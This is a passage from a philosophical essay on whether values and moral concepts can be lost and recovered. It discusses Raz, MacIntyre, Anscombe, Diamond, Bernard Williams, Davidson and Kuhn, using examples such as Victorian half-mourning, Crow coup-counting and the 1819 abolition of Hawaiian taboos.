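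His exception for accidents presumably covers events like the burning of a library. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, and only seven survive complete. Suppose the last copy of the last tragedy had burned too, and everyone who remembered one had died. If the value of tragedy would then have stopped existing, it had always depended on copies and memories, so a value does need something to sustain it after its practice ends. If the value would have continued to exist, it is hard to see what difference that would make to anybody.

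"Accidentally" is also a strange word for how most values passed on through shared practice are lost, because the deaths of old people, unlike fires, are not accidents. In a community that writes little down, a value known only to the old will disappear within a few decades unless someone younger learns it from them.

People may lose a value even while the practice is flourishing. Raz observes that the early Victorian novel turned into the mid-Victorian novel as the standards for judging novels shifted, and that people often don't notice such changes at the time. A variation catches on, or one interpretation of an unclear standard becomes widely accepted, and people come to treat it as the norm. Novelists never stopped writing, so there was no obvious moment to record the older standard. Similarly, people went on using the word "mourning" after its rules had gone.

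### Williams, Korsgaard and Pippin

The 2003 book of Raz's lectures includes replies from three philosophers. Bernard Williams was the most sceptical of them about the existence of values. Domazet (2009), in *On What Value, My Lord?*, reports that Williams said he did not understand what it means for a value to exist. Raz had explained how a value begins, but not what it means for one to continue without the practice that created it.

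Williams also attacked Raz's claim that a value, once it has come into being, "bears on everything, without restriction". Williams supposed that most liberal political values came into being in the eighteenth century. If they also applied to all earlier times, ancient and medieval people must have failed to recognise values that were available to them. Williams asked why these values had "only burst on the world in the eighteenth century". He thought Raz was right to draw attention to the history of values, but could have done so without any theory of their existence.

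In his answer, Raz conceded that political values apply only in certain political contexts, and agreed that debating liberalism with King Arthur or a medieval pope would be senseless. Domazet thinks that Raz all but abandoned his metaphysical thesis for values of this kind. That is a little harsh, because Raz had argued in the lectures that people judge things as members of kinds, so features that make a Byzantine church good might spoil a Gothic one. But the concession matters for lost values, because a value that applies only to acts of a certain kind may persist when nobody can perform them. A defender of Raz could then say that the honour of counting coup still existed during the reservation years, and Lear could reply that its existence did not help a young man who wanted to earn it.

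Domazet suggests keeping most of Raz's account but dropping its talk of existence. A value that has emerged from a practice would then bear on everyone who could have known about it. This seems an improvement because it ties a value to what particular people can find out. It also allows a value to stop bearing on later generations who can no longer learn about it, which is close to what people usually mean when they say a value has been lost.

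Christine Korsgaard thought Raz had looked for the source of value in the wrong place. *The Dependence of Value on Humanity* (Korsgaard 2003) starts from Kant's view that the fundamental characteristic of humanity is the power to set ends, and concludes that humanity is the ultimate source of value. People still have this power, so they could make a lost value their end again. The widow in Leeds has already done so, but her choice alone does not bring the custom back.

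Robert Pippin asked how many people it takes to sustain a value. In a passage that the essay on aesthetic politics quotes, he imagines two people who form a small cult and begin to treat all animals as having exactly the same moral status as persons, and he asks whether two people, or even one, would be enough to bring a value into existence. Pippin holds that values "function as reasons for action", so a society's acknowledgement of a value must be able to help explain what its members do. The essay adds the case of someone who dresses in Renaissance clothes alone at home, and its author takes Raz to allow that even one such person could make the old value exist again.

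Pippin's question about beginnings applies equally to endings. It is hard to say whether half-mourning ended with the last shop that sold the clothes, the last widow who wore them or the last neighbour who knew what they meant. For Raz, the answer matters little because the value persists in any case. If Pippin is right, the answer is important, because a value that gives nobody a reason to act can no longer explain anything people do, and it loses this authority even if archives preserve a good record of it.

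In his reply to the three critics, Raz (2007) called the lectures a first "stab" at a subject he hoped to explore at greater length. The lectures are strongest on how values begin, but Williams's complaint seems correct about how values continue.

### Goods that only participants can have

Greek tragedy is a convenient example for Raz because a play can outlast the activities that produced it. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) is more helpful about values whose activities leave no such product. MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn, by offering candy for playing and more for winning. As long as the candy is the only attraction, the child has every reason to cheat. But in time the child may enjoy the analysis, imagination and competition that chess demands, and then cheating would spoil what the child wants.

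Candy given as a reward for playing chess is an external good, because there are plenty of other ways to get it. MacIntyre calls the goods of playing well internal because people can have them only by playing chess or some very similar game, and because only those with experience of taking part can recognise them.

The claim about recognition is the more doubtful of the two. A Crow woman who had never planted a coup-stick could presumably still tell a great deed from a small one, because she had taken part in the practice in other ways. MacIntyre similarly says that a competent judge of portrait painting must be either a painter or someone willing to learn systematically what painters have to teach. But such a learner needs a teacher. When the last practitioners and their pupils have died, a newcomer has only the records and her experience of other practices. Understanding may therefore outlast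 a practice by about a lifetime and become patchier after that.

The claim about having the goods needs no such allowance. A historian can read the letters of two friends whose kind of friendship no longer exists, and understand perfectly well what was good about it, without having such a friend. Raz says that people can pursue friendship only through its specific forms, although he allows for some innovation. People who have lost one form of friendship can still have friends, but admiring the lost form does not give them a friendship of that kind.

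Tragedy had goods of both sorts. Athenian playwrights competed at a festival of the god Dionysus, and citizens sang and danced in the chorus. A modern reader can appreciate how Sophocles builds a plot, possibly better than some of the men in the original audience, but cannot have what a citizen had when he danced for his city and a god it worshipped. Raz is right that the excellence of the plays has survived, but the good of dancing in that chorus has survived only in the sense that people can know something about it.

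A value is therefore most plausibly unrecoverable when people can realise it only by taking part in the practice. If the value lies in works that others can read or look at, anyone who calls it unrecoverable has to show that the works are gone or that nobody can understand them any longer.

Even a value that only participants can realise may be easy to recover. Suppose everyone stopped playing chess for two hundred years. The game would be dormant, but two people who found a board and a rulebook could start again in an afternoon. They would play badly, but they would soon have some of the enjoyment that MacIntyre describes, and the recorded games of old masters would help them improve. Half-mourning and counting coup are much harder to restart, because two willing people are not enough. Raz says new forms of the good need "the density of repeated actions and interactions" before they are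 definite enough for people to pursue deliberately. People restarting a practice from records would presumably have to supply the same density before they knew quite what they were aiming at.

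## Moral words that outlast the setting that gave them sense

Anyone could see that the Crow had stopped raiding and counting coup. A loss is harder to notice when people keep using a moral word after the beliefs or customs behind it have gone. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that this had happened to "ought", one of the most common moral words in English.

### A verdict without a judge

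Anscombe, who taught philosophy at Oxford, objected to the special moral "ought", which people say with a certain weight and which suggests an absolute verdict on an action, like "guilty" in a courtroom. She accepted most uses of the word, as in "machinery ought to be oiled", which means that it runs badly without oil.

Anscombe thought the explanation lay in history. Aristotle called people unjust or disgraceful, but he had no blanket term for everything that is forbidden. Christians took their ethics from the Torah and so saw virtue as something God's law requires. Over many centuries they came to speak of being bound, permitted or excused, as people are by a law. A Greek verb for making a mistake, or missing the mark, came to mean sinning. Later, many people stopped believing in the lawgiver but kept talking the same way.

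Anscombe compared this to a society that has abolished and forgotten its criminal law and courts, but where people still call one another criminals. A philosopher who came across them might decide that "criminal" expressed a special sentiment. Anscombe thought David Hume had in effect decided the same about obligation. She said the moral "ought" had become "a word of mere mesmeric force".

She considered several replacements for the divine lawgiver. Kant had said that each person legislates for himself, but she thought this was no better than calling every decision a vote won by one to nil. She rejected the norms of a society because they may be wicked, and a contract because it cannot bind people who don't know they have made one. She saw no harm in treating the virtues as a norm for human beings, as a full set of teeth is, but a norm of that kind is not a law. She therefore advised people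 to call an act unjust, untruthful or unchaste instead of "morally wrong".

This advice replaces a thin concept with thick ones, so it works only if people still have the thick ones. Someone who has no idea why anyone cared about chastity gains little by replacing "wrong" with "unchaste". Murdoch doubted that people still had these thick concepts. In the essay where she complained of a general loss of concepts, she wrote that people no longer use "a spread-out substantial picture of the manifold virtues" (quoted in the blog post *we have suffered*, 2014).

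Anscombe criticizes people who keep the language of law while rejecting everything that could make it law. Conant's example is Kai Nielsen, an atheist philosopher who still wanted to speak of what is permitted and prohibited. Nielsen described moral rules as conventions that each person is free to reject, but a rule that people can cancel whenever they like does not prohibit them from doing anything. Conant distinguishes Anscombe's view from the one Dostoevsky gave to Ivan Karamazov, that everything is permitted if God does not exist. An atheist can still have excellent reasons not to cheat his grocer.

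Anscombe was a Catholic, and she thought that some acts, such as having a man punished for a crime he plainly did not commit, are forbidden whatever the consequences. She accused every well-known English academic moral philosopher since Henry Sidgwick, in the nineteenth century, of leaving no room for such prohibitions. Frey (2020) argues that the need for these prohibitions unifies the essay. Yet by Anscombe's own account, people can keep them without the moral "ought", because they can see that punishing the innocent is unjust and refuse to do it for that reason.

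### The ruined sciences

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre extended this diagnosis from "ought" to nearly the whole moral vocabulary. He begins by imagining that the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Generations later, people try to revive science from charred pages and instruments that nobody knows how to use. They argue about relativity and phlogiston, and their children "recite as incantations some of the theorems of Euclid" (quoted in First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*). Almost nobody realises that what they are doing is not science. MacIntyre suggests that modern moral language is in the same state.

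*There are fragments left*, a post on the blog Butterflies and Wheels, objects that science is a method based on experience as well as a body of facts, and would not simply disappear when schools stopped teaching it. That seems right, since MacIntyre's pseudo-scientists could drop a stone or heat a metal and would eventually find that their theories failed. But the moral case may be worse, because it is much less clear what would correct people who had misunderstood justice.

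MacIntyre's evidence comes from the way people argue. One person says that no modern war can be just, because nobody can reliably separate soldiers from civilians. Another says that only strong armies keep the peace, and a third defends wars that liberate the oppressed. Each can make a valid argument, but they start from justice, survival and liberation, and they share no way of weighing these against each other. Yet each claims to be stating more than a preference. Someone who says "because it is your duty" means to give a reason that holds no matter who says it, unlike someone who says "because I want you to". MacIntyre thinks people argue like this because they have inherited pieces of several older ways of thinking without the beliefs that once explained them.

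He acknowledges a simpler explanation, that moral disputes may always have been endless. Observing present-day arguments cannot settle which explanation is correct, so he also needs a historical case in which people kept using moral words after the words had lost their sense.

### Taboo in Tonga and Hawaii

MacIntyre takes his example from Polynesia, where English sailors on Captain Cook's third voyage were surprised that men and women were not allowed to eat together. The islanders told them that it was taboo, but the sailors could learn little about what that meant. MacIntyre infers that the islanders no longer understood the word themselves, though he admits that he is speculating. Following the anthropologists Franz Steiner and Mary Douglas, he supposes that taboo rules often begin within a system of beliefs that makes sense of them, and later survive as bare prohibitions. As support,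 he notes that King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819 easily and with little social consequence.

His inference from the sailors' failure is weak. Cook learned the word in Tonga, about 5,000 kilometres from Hawaii. In a 1777 journal entry, quoted in EVS Translations' *And now Captain Cook Part 3* (2013), he describes Tongans who would not sit down or eat and who explained that they were taboo. He writes that the word has "a very comprehensive meaning" but generally signifies that something is forbidden. This sounds more like a rich concept that a visitor had half understood than an empty one. The University of Toronto's *Colonial borrowing from 'exotic' languages* credits Cook with a knowledge of Polynesian life that deepened over his voyages, but it also warns of misunderstandings where people could communicate only by signs. A sailor who asked about ritual in gestures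 and got a short answer could not tell from it how much the other person knew.

The events of 1819 do not fit MacIntyre's account well either. Kamehameha I had died in May, and Kaʻahumanu, one of his widows, shared power with the new king, Kamehameha II. She wanted to end the taboos, which barred even the highest-ranking women from eating pork, bananas and coconuts, or from eating with men. In November Kamehameha II publicly ate with the women, then ordered the temples destroyed. His cousin Kekuaokalani took up arms to defend the old religion, and that December he and his wife Manono, who fought beside him, died in battle at Kuamoʻo.

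The taboos fell quickly, but not without bloodshed. Kaʻahumanu knew exactly how the rules affected her. Historians also note that Hawaiians had by then watched foreigners break the taboos without harm for forty years. The rules had evidently lost their authority for some chiefs and not others, but there is little sign that anyone had stopped understanding them.

MacIntyre could keep his thesis without the Hawaiian example, but he would then have to establish it from modern morality alone. He would have to show that words such as "duty" once depended on a wider system of belief, that this system has disappeared, and that nothing has replaced it. He would also have to show that people today cannot make sense of these words, which is a much stronger claim than that they cannot win arguments with them. MacIntyre allows that rules may acquire a new status after losing their original setting.

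### Having a concept and having a word

Anscombe and MacIntyre say little about what someone lacks if she still has a word but has lost the concept. Cora Diamond's "Losing Your Concepts" is more helpful. Diamond argues that having a concept takes more than being able to sort things with a word. A zoologist can tell *Homo sapiens* from every other species, but having the concept of a human being also involves taking part in a way of living in which people name their babies, bury their dead and do not think of a stranger as meat. Diamond calls this "life-with-the-concept". The concept does not simply add approval to the biological label, since a murderer is also a human being.

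Diamond's account explains how a word can outlast its concept. People can easily learn from a book which things a word applies to, but that is only part of the concept. A museum curator can separate half-mourning dresses from ordinary mauve ones without a mistake, even though nobody around her treats anyone differently because of what the dresses meant.

Some concepts may be too basic to lose. According to Just's review of *Cora Diamond on Ethics*, David Cerbone's essay in that collection argues that certain concepts are an inescapable part of being human, with hope as the main example. If Cerbone is right, a people might lose a particular form of hope, such as the hope of rising from the dead, but could not lose hope altogether.

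Forsberg gives "research" as an example of a concept that people can lose without great upheaval. Doing research involves not knowing what one will find or whether it will be useful, but scholars now have to justify their research in advance by its usefulness. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Forsberg holds that they become confused about the point of their own work because they have not realized that the concept has shifted. The shift seems real, but academics constantly complain about grant applications, so this is a poor example of a loss that goes unnoticed.

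Roger Teichmann's *Conceptual Corruption* (2022) asks whether a concept can disappear at all. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance they called phlogiston. When the theory failed, the word had no use except in sentences like "There is no such thing as phlogiston". People still understand that sentence, which suggests that the concept survives. If the concept disappeared because the word can no longer help explain burning, then there was never a concept to lose, since phlogiston never existed and the word never could explain burning. Diamond's distinction helps describe what changed, since people today can say what phlogiston was supposed to be but no longer think about fire in terms of it.

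A similar puzzle arises about Anscombe's "ought". If the word has a special moral sense, it isn't empty, but if it has no sense, it is hard to see what she was criticising. Teichmann thinks she can accept either description, because confused use produces confused meaning. He also suspects a kind of dishonesty in some of these uses, where people fall back on favoured vocabulary such as "elitist", "best practice" and "morally ought". On his view, speakers may be partly to blame for a corrupted concept, whereas the Crow were not to blame for the disappearance of the buffalo.

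Conant discusses a related objection, that a critic who can identify a concept well enough to attack it has already shown that it is intelligible. He thinks the objection has some merit but misses what the critics are saying. Anscombe can explain clearly what "criminal" means in a country that has courts, but she argues that people who have no courts, and have forgotten that there ever were any, cannot mean the same thing by the word.

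### When a new use is a loss

Words often change their uses, usually without harm, as "taboo" did. EVS Translations says English speakers use it much as Tongans did, which is hard to reconcile with Cook's remark that its meaning was comprehensive. A Londoner who calls salaries a taboo subject isn't invoking anything sacred, but he isn't confused either, because what he means doesn't depend on Polynesian religion.

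This suggests that a concept has been lost, or at least damaged, rather than merely changed, when people still rely on the word for something that only the old setting made possible. Nielsen wanted "prohibited" to keep its force after he had made every prohibition optional. The society without courts would be in the same position if people there still locked someone up for being "a criminal".

It is less clear that the moral "ought" fails this test. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz borrows Wilfrid Sellars's idea that a concept places a thing "in a space of implications". A word that people applied whenever a certain thing appeared, but from which nobody could infer anything, would be an empty label. But "ought" still has many implications that don't require a divine judge. When people agree that someone ought to have kept a promise, they expect an apology or an excuse, and they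 think the person it was made to is entitled to complain.

Anscombe's argument is stronger for a narrower range of cases. Suppose a man kills a hermit whom nobody will miss, and no one ever finds out. Most people, including most atheists, would say that he is guilty whether or not anyone ever blames him. A believer in divine law can say that God has judged him. An atheist can say that the killing was unjust, but if she feels that there is some further verdict against him, it is hard to say whose verdict it is.

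### How people could discover their own loss

MacIntyre accepts that his thesis is bound to look implausible, because if it is true, hardly anyone recognises the condition they are in. He also thinks philosophers who only analyse present-day language could never discover the disorder, since they would describe disordered concepts just as carefully as sound ones. He turns instead to history, specifically the kind that treats some periods as better ordered than others. But as he notes in his preface, if his culture has lost its moral standards, it isn't obvious what standard he can use to call the loss a calamity.

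The problem is less serious if no loss is complete or universal. Anscombe still believed in a divine lawgiver, so she could compare her own use of "ought" with that of colleagues who did not. Readers can also notice a difference in old books. Anscombe says that anyone who expounds Aristotle in modern moral terms should constantly feel like someone "whose jaws have somehow got out of alignment". A reader can feel this without knowing beforehand that anything is wrong, but she can't tell from the feeling whether modern people have lost Aristotle's way of thinking or Aristotle lacked an idea of obligation that later people were right to develop.

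Hella Haasse's novel *The Black Lake*, which Just discusses, shows why examining one's own words may not be enough. Its narrator, a Dutch boy growing up in colonial Java, believes that a Javanese boy called Oeroeg is his friend. Both communities despise Oeroeg for the association, and he grows up to help lead the independence movement. The narrator realises only as an adult that he never really knew Oeroeg. He still had the concept of friendship, but to find his mistake he needed to know what the relationship had been like for Oeroeg, which he could not have learned by thinking harder about the word "friend".

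MacIntyre makes his thesis harder to test by suggesting that academic historians have missed the catastrophe because their neutral methods are among its results. Anscombe's claim is easier to check. Believers in natural divine law could say that God made the law and announced it through each adult's knowledge of good and evil. If people who now speak of a moral law cannot say who made it or how it was announced, and cannot explain why they no longer need to, that is evidence of a loss. If they can explain why, the concept has probably changed without being lost.

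### Whether the past was in better order

A concept can lose its setting only if it once had one. Peter Sedgwick, reviewing *After Virtue* in 1982, called MacIntyre a supplier of "moral silhouettes", shadow-figures from past centuries who can strike only a few poses. Sedgwick had a point, because Christians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries fought one another for generations over what God required, even though they shared a God and a Bible.

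MacIntyre can reply that people in a well-ordered moral culture may still disagree, as Victorians did about the rules of mourning, so long as they believe there is a right answer. But people arguing about abortion today believe this too, as MacIntyre emphasises, so he has to show that earlier people also had an accepted way of finding the answer. Some did, such as Catholics who accepted the same church authorities, but some communities still have one now.

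Anscombe's history is also open to challenge. She says that Protestants largely gave up the idea of divine law at the Reformation, because they taught that God gave the law to show people that they could not obey it. But in 1690 the Protestant philosopher John Locke wrote that people judge whether their actions are sins or duties by comparing them with God's law. Even if she dated the change too early, her argument about "ought" can still hold, because it requires only that many people now use the word without believing in a lawgiver. MacIntyre's larger claim, that moral language as a whole was once in order and no longer is, has much less support.

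### What it costs to drop a concept

Losing a concept is not always a misfortune, and nobody misses phlogiston. Queloz quotes Diamond's complaint that there is often "no recognition at all of what the good is of concepts" and tries to say what that good is. He argues that people should keep, adopt or abandon concepts according to their present conceptual needs, not according to what would be best for everyone at all times. When people abandon a concept, they close off a pattern of reasoning, and certain considerations no longer count as reasons for them.

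If this is right, people lose nothing by dropping a concept when they no longer need it or when another concept meets the need at least as well. Oxygen explained burning better than phlogiston did, and people in a republic have little use for lese-majesty, the offence of insulting a monarch. But half-mourning met a need that remains, and no other custom meets it. Eighteen months after a death, a widow's colleagues may not know whether to invite her to a party. There were good reasons to give up a code that confined women, but people lost something useful by giving it up.

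Queloz also gives a reason to hesitate over Anscombe's advice. He argues that people sometimes need vague, superficial or even conflicting concepts. Suppose a Catholic and an atheist sit on the same hospital ethics committee. They may disagree about what justice requires and share no idea of chastity, but both can say that a proposal would be wrong and argue about why. If they gave up the word "wrong", they would find it harder to state what they disagree about. This shared use may be the sort of new status that MacIntyre thought moral words had failed to find.

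However, needs are not always independent of concepts. An old Crow warrior on the reservation felt a need to count coup because he had grown up caring about it, and his great-grandchildren might not feel that need at all. If they asked only which concepts they now needed, they could conclude that the loss had done them no harm, simply because it was complete. It is safer to start with needs that people can recognise without the lost concept, such as the need to know whom they can rely on in danger, and ask whether anything else now meets them.

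## Understanding an outlook that nobody can live by any more

People can learn what a lost concept meant without being able to take up the life it belonged to. A Crow child today can read what Joe Medicine Crow did to become a war chief, but she can't become one by reading about it. Bernard Williams wrote about this gap between understanding an outlook and adopting it, first in the paper *The Truth in Relativism* (1974–75) and more fully in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

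### Real options

Williams calls an outlook a real option for a group if they already hold it or could adopt it in the actual circumstances of their time, without losing touch with reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Those who adopt it must also be able to make sense of the change afterwards. Two outlooks are in real confrontation when both are real options for some group at a given time. The confrontation is notional when people know about both outlooks but at least one is not a real option for them.

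The widow in Leeds could convert to Judaism and mourn in the stages her neighbour keeps. She would have to change much of her life, but there are rabbis to teach her and a community to join, so this is a real option. Williams gives the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai as examples of outlooks that are not real options. "There is no way of living them", he writes. A chief needs followers who depend on him for protection and have no police to call instead. A few enthusiasts on a farm could not reproduce that, and Williams thinks re-enacting it across a modern industrial society would require a vast illusion.

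People can live by a very old outlook. Benedictine monks follow one written down as a rule in the sixth century, and a man can still join them because monks have kept teaching the rule to newcomers.

Williams's definition combines two obstacles that someone trying to revive a value would have to treat differently. One is the loss of a practice, as with the would-be chief who has no followers. The other is the loss of an outlook's authority. A man who wanted to believe that God had assigned everyone a rank might find plenty of people to join him, but he would have to forget much of what he knows about how societies arrange their ranks.

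Whether an outlook is a real option also depends on what people hold fixed about their situation. Williams points out that an outlook might become possible if that situation changed, so one has to ask whether they could change it. People may misjudge their options because they are in the grip of a fantasy or because they do not realise what another outlook could offer them. Sometimes people can move between two outlooks in only one direction. Members of surviving traditional societies can take up some version of modern technological life, but Williams thinks that modern people cannot take up those societies' ways of life, "despite the passionate nostalgia of many".

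The samurai example needs some care because most people in medieval Japan were not samurai and had little chance of becoming one, so a samurai's life was hardly a real option for them either. Later Japanese writers reinvented bushido, the samurai's code, but they did not bring back the lords and retainers.

### No way back to innocence

Williams thinks that modern people question their own societies more widely and deeply than people used to, and that they cannot decide to stop. He quotes Thomas Paine's remark that "though man may be kept ignorant, he cannot be made ignorant." A woman can try to think less about her way of life, but if she succeeds, she will have forgotten what she was trying to do. Some people in her society won't want to forget, and they will keep reminding her.

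This matters most for attempts to restore the supposedly contented hierarchies of the past. If those societies were ever contented, their charm depended on people not understanding how their ranks had come about. Anyone who rebuilt one today would have to stop people from asking questions they already know how to ask. Williams says such attempts are often "ludicrous on a small scale and hideous on a larger one". He did not believe in a lost age of harmony, and he thought MacIntyre showed "a certain weakness for the myth".

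Paine is right that nobody can make adults forget that other people live differently, but their grandchildren may never learn it. Williams accepts that reflection can decline, and denies only that people can consciously return themselves to a less reflective state. A society might therefore gradually lose its awareness of other ways of life, even though it could not have chosen to.

### Knowledge that reflection takes away

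People lose something through reflection even when nobody wants to return to their earlier outlook. Williams argues that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, and his argument depends on thick concepts such as "coward".

Bernard Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society whose members all use the same thick concepts and hardly ever question them. Suppose their headman calls a boy F, where F is one of their words of praise or blame. To know that the boy is F, the headman must believe it, it must be true, and it must be no accident that his belief is true. The headman can meet the last condition, since he would take the word back if he learned that the boy had done something else. It is harder to say whether the statement can be true at all, because a visitor who does not share the concept will never say that the boy is F.

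Williams answers with an example from school slang, in which pupils call one building Weeds and only pupils may use the name. A visitor can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can say that Smith said so and that what Smith said is true. A thick concept is a harder case, because the visitor has no word of his own that picks out the same things. Even so, he can't use the local word because he does not belong to the society, and the headman need not have made any mistake in using it.

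Suppose the people in this society begin to ask whether this is a good way to judge boys. They hear of peoples who judge differently, or find that the concept relied on a false belief, and they stop using it. Their earlier statements do not become false, and they did know what they thought they knew. But they can no longer form beliefs of that kind, so they have lost a sort of knowledge that used to guide them. More abstract words like "right" do not replace it, because the facts do not control how people apply "right" in the way that they control how people apply "coward".

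The argument depends on how one interprets the headman. If he was trying to find out how human beings in general should judge one another, his statement had implications he had never considered, and some were probably wrong, so he had no knowledge to lose. Williams prefers to interpret the statement as simply part of how the headman's people lived, in which case it implied nothing so general and he did have knowledge. This interpretation suits an imaginary society without reflection better than a real one. The Victorians who called bright clothes on a mourner immoral, for example, were arguing about mourning in print, and some of them surely thought that people elsewhere ought to agree.

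If Williams is right, reflection first removes a moral word's authority. People who have just given up the word still understand it at least as well as any anthropologist could, but their grandchildren will have to learn it from them or from records.

Bernard Williams did not think that people who lose ethical knowledge through reflection should try to get it back by suppressing reflection. He compared them to a woman who finds that having children has disrupted her life, and who could not regain her earlier state by killing them. Such people may learn more about history and human nature and understand ethics better. To go on living by their remaining thick concepts, they need a kind of confidence, which comes more from upbringing, institutions and public discussion than from philosophy.

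### Conversion or conversation

Williams used the idea of a real option to limit moral judgement. Under what he called the relativism of distance, people can properly call an outlook right or wrong only when they are in real confrontation with it. This limit is specific to ethics. Phlogiston theory is still false, even though nobody could now live as a convinced believer in it. By 1985 he had qualified the view, because modern ideas of justice descend from older ones and people may reasonably apply them to the past. He also restricted it to distance in time, because he thought all of today's cultures are in real confrontation with one another.

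Fricker (2020), in *Bernard Williams as a Philosopher of Ethical Freedom*, objects that the possibility of conversion contributes very little to this view. It is hard to see why people should withhold judgement on an outlook merely because they could not adopt it. A modern reader could no more become a Spartan than a Bronze Age chief, but that seems a poor reason to say nothing about how the Spartans treated their serfs. The possibility of conversion also does not explain why distance in time should differ from distance in space. A group of Londoners could not join some present-day cultures, but Williams still allows them to judge those cultures.

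Fricker finds a better idea in a passing remark in *The Truth in Relativism*, where Williams says that judgements across a notional confrontation lack the connection with people's own concerns that "gives any point or substance to appraisal". Fricker takes this to mean that what matters is whether an outlook can still contribute to a real or imagined conversation that helps people decide how to live. This explains the difference between distance in time and distance in space. Once people have to decide how to deal with a living culture, that conversation has already begun, whereas judging a vanished culture right or wrong is usually idle.

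Fricker's objection seems correct about moral judgement. But someone who wants to know whether a value is recoverable needs to know whether people could convert to the outlook it belongs to, so Williams's idea of a real option remains useful for that purpose. Fricker's alternative also highlights that people might be unable to adopt an outlook but still able to argue with it, a possibility that Williams's distinction obscures.

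### Davidson's argument against alien schemes

People can argue with an outlook only if they understand it. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Putnam says that Williams relied on the idea of incommensurability, which Thomas Kuhn had used to describe scientific theories whose concepts do not match. Williams thought it a wild exaggeration to treat rival theories as separate forms of life, but thought the description might suit cultures that really were separate. If cultures can differ this much, later people might be completely unable to understand an earlier outlook.

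In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that nobody can make sense of such a possibility.

1. People who have a conceptual scheme have a language, and two groups share a scheme if they can translate each other's languages.
2. A scheme completely different from that of English speakers would therefore need a language that they could not translate at all.
3. To recognise it as a language anyway, they would need some other test. The usual suggestion is that a language organises the world or experience, or else fits them.
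4. Nobody can organise a closet except by arranging the things in it. A language that organised the world would have to pick out many of the same things as English does, so English speakers could translate that much of it.
5. To say that a set of sentences fits all possible evidence is only to say that the sentences are true.
6. A completely alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
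7. Nobody understands what it is for sentences in a language to be true independently of translating them into a language they know.
8. So nobody can make sense of a completely alien scheme.

The argument depends mostly on the seventh premise, which Davidson bases on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth. To state when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, an English speaker has to say that it is true if and only if snow is white, and in doing so she translates it. One might object that she could watch two strangers talk, understand none of it, see them meet at a bridge the next day, and conclude that they had told each other something true. Davidson could answer that she has already begun to interpret them, since she credits them with a plan to meet there.

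Davidson then considers languages that people can translate only in part. Suppose a friend looks at a ketch and admires the "handsome yawl". He may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. A listener has to work out what he believes and what he means at the same time, and she can start only by assuming that he is right about most things, which Davidson calls charity. Davidson concludes that when other people think differently, no evidence can force anyone to say that their concepts differ rather than their beliefs.

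This argument counts against some sweeping claims about loss. MacIntyre comes close to suggesting that most of what people say about justice makes no sense. An interpreter who reached that conclusion would have reason to suspect her own interpretation. But the argument is compatible with smaller losses. Davidson says that failures of translation make sense when they are "local enough", because people can identify them against a background of successful translation. A single moral word that later speakers cannot understand would be a local failure.

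Davidson's listener also has a living friend beside them and can see the boat. The Roman priests of Mars had the words of their hymns, but the hymns' composers were dead. Even if every language can be translated in principle, later people may not have enough evidence to translate a particular one.

### Learning without translating

Davidson remarks that Kuhn is "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", and that he does so in the language of people who came after it. If Kuhn can explain the old chemistry in modern English, the old concepts cannot be so alien.

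Kuhn replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that critics like Davidson had confused translating a language with learning it. A translator replaces foreign words with words he already has, while a learner finds out what people apply their words to, much as a child does, and may come to speak the language well without being able to translate all of it. The French, for example, call honey, wool, a gentle slope and under-seasoned soup *doux*, and no English word covers the same range. Kuhn thought that historians of chemistry teach readers a small piece of an old language when they show them how to use "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" together, as eighteenth-century chemists did.

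Davidson could say that English speakers who learn these words have enlarged English, so it can now express the old ideas. To that extent the dispute is about what to call translation. But the difference between translating a word and learning how it was used matters to anyone trying to recover a value. A dictionary could translate "coup" as "brave deed in battle", and a reader who had only the dictionary would probably have given Carson Walks Over Ice credit for his elephants. To see why the elders refused, she would have to learn how the Crow used the word, which takes time and either good records or a teacher.

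Translators who skip this learning may not notice what they missed. In The Threepenny Review's *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, Williams recalls R. G. Collingwood's complaint about older Oxford colleagues who insisted on translating a Greek expression as "moral obligation" and then found fault with what the Greeks said about it. Collingwood compared them to a man who believes the Greek word for a trireme means "steamer" and, when told that Greek writers describe steamers badly, concludes that the Greeks had the wrong theory of steamers. Davidson's principle of charity would have helped here, since a translator who follows it revises the translation before concluding that the Greeks were wrong.

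### Sentences that nobody can assert

The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed the sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus, who held that mercury treats syphilis because the metal is the sign of the planet Mercury, and the planet is the sign of the marketplace, where people catch the disease. This reasoning is easy to translate into English, but a doctor today could not seriously assert it. She would also hardly know how to argue against it, because nothing she counts as evidence bears on whether a planet is the sign of a marketplace.

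Hacking argued that a sentence can be true or false only if people have some way of reasoning about it, and that ways of reasoning begin at particular times. He thought Babylonian mathematicians could not have considered whether some of Euclid's theorems were true, because they had no practice of geometrical proof.

A simpler response is that Paracelsus was wrong. Williams says that magic involves claims about causes, so outsiders who understand causes better can call it false. That seems right about whether mercury cures syphilis, which doctors can test, but less clearly right about Paracelsus's claims about the planet and the marketplace. *Scientific styles, plain truth, and truthfulness* (2018) argues that Renaissance medicine, medieval demonology and magical thinking all meet Hacking's criteria for a scientific style of thinking. This is awkward for Hacking's account, because if each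 style sets its own standard of truth, it is hard to say what Paracelsus got wrong.

Some moral sentences are now in a similar position. A Victorian might have said that a widow had gone into mauve too soon. Anyone who reads about half-mourning can understand this remark and even work out whether other Victorians would have agreed. But nobody could seriously say it of a colleague today, and the colleague would not know how to defend herself. The outlook behind the remark has lost its authority, and perhaps its practices, but readers can still understand it. Hacking's example therefore does not show that an old outlook can become incomprehensible. Understanding is more likely to disappear when the records are too sparse or nobody has learned to read them.

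### What Williams found in the Greeks

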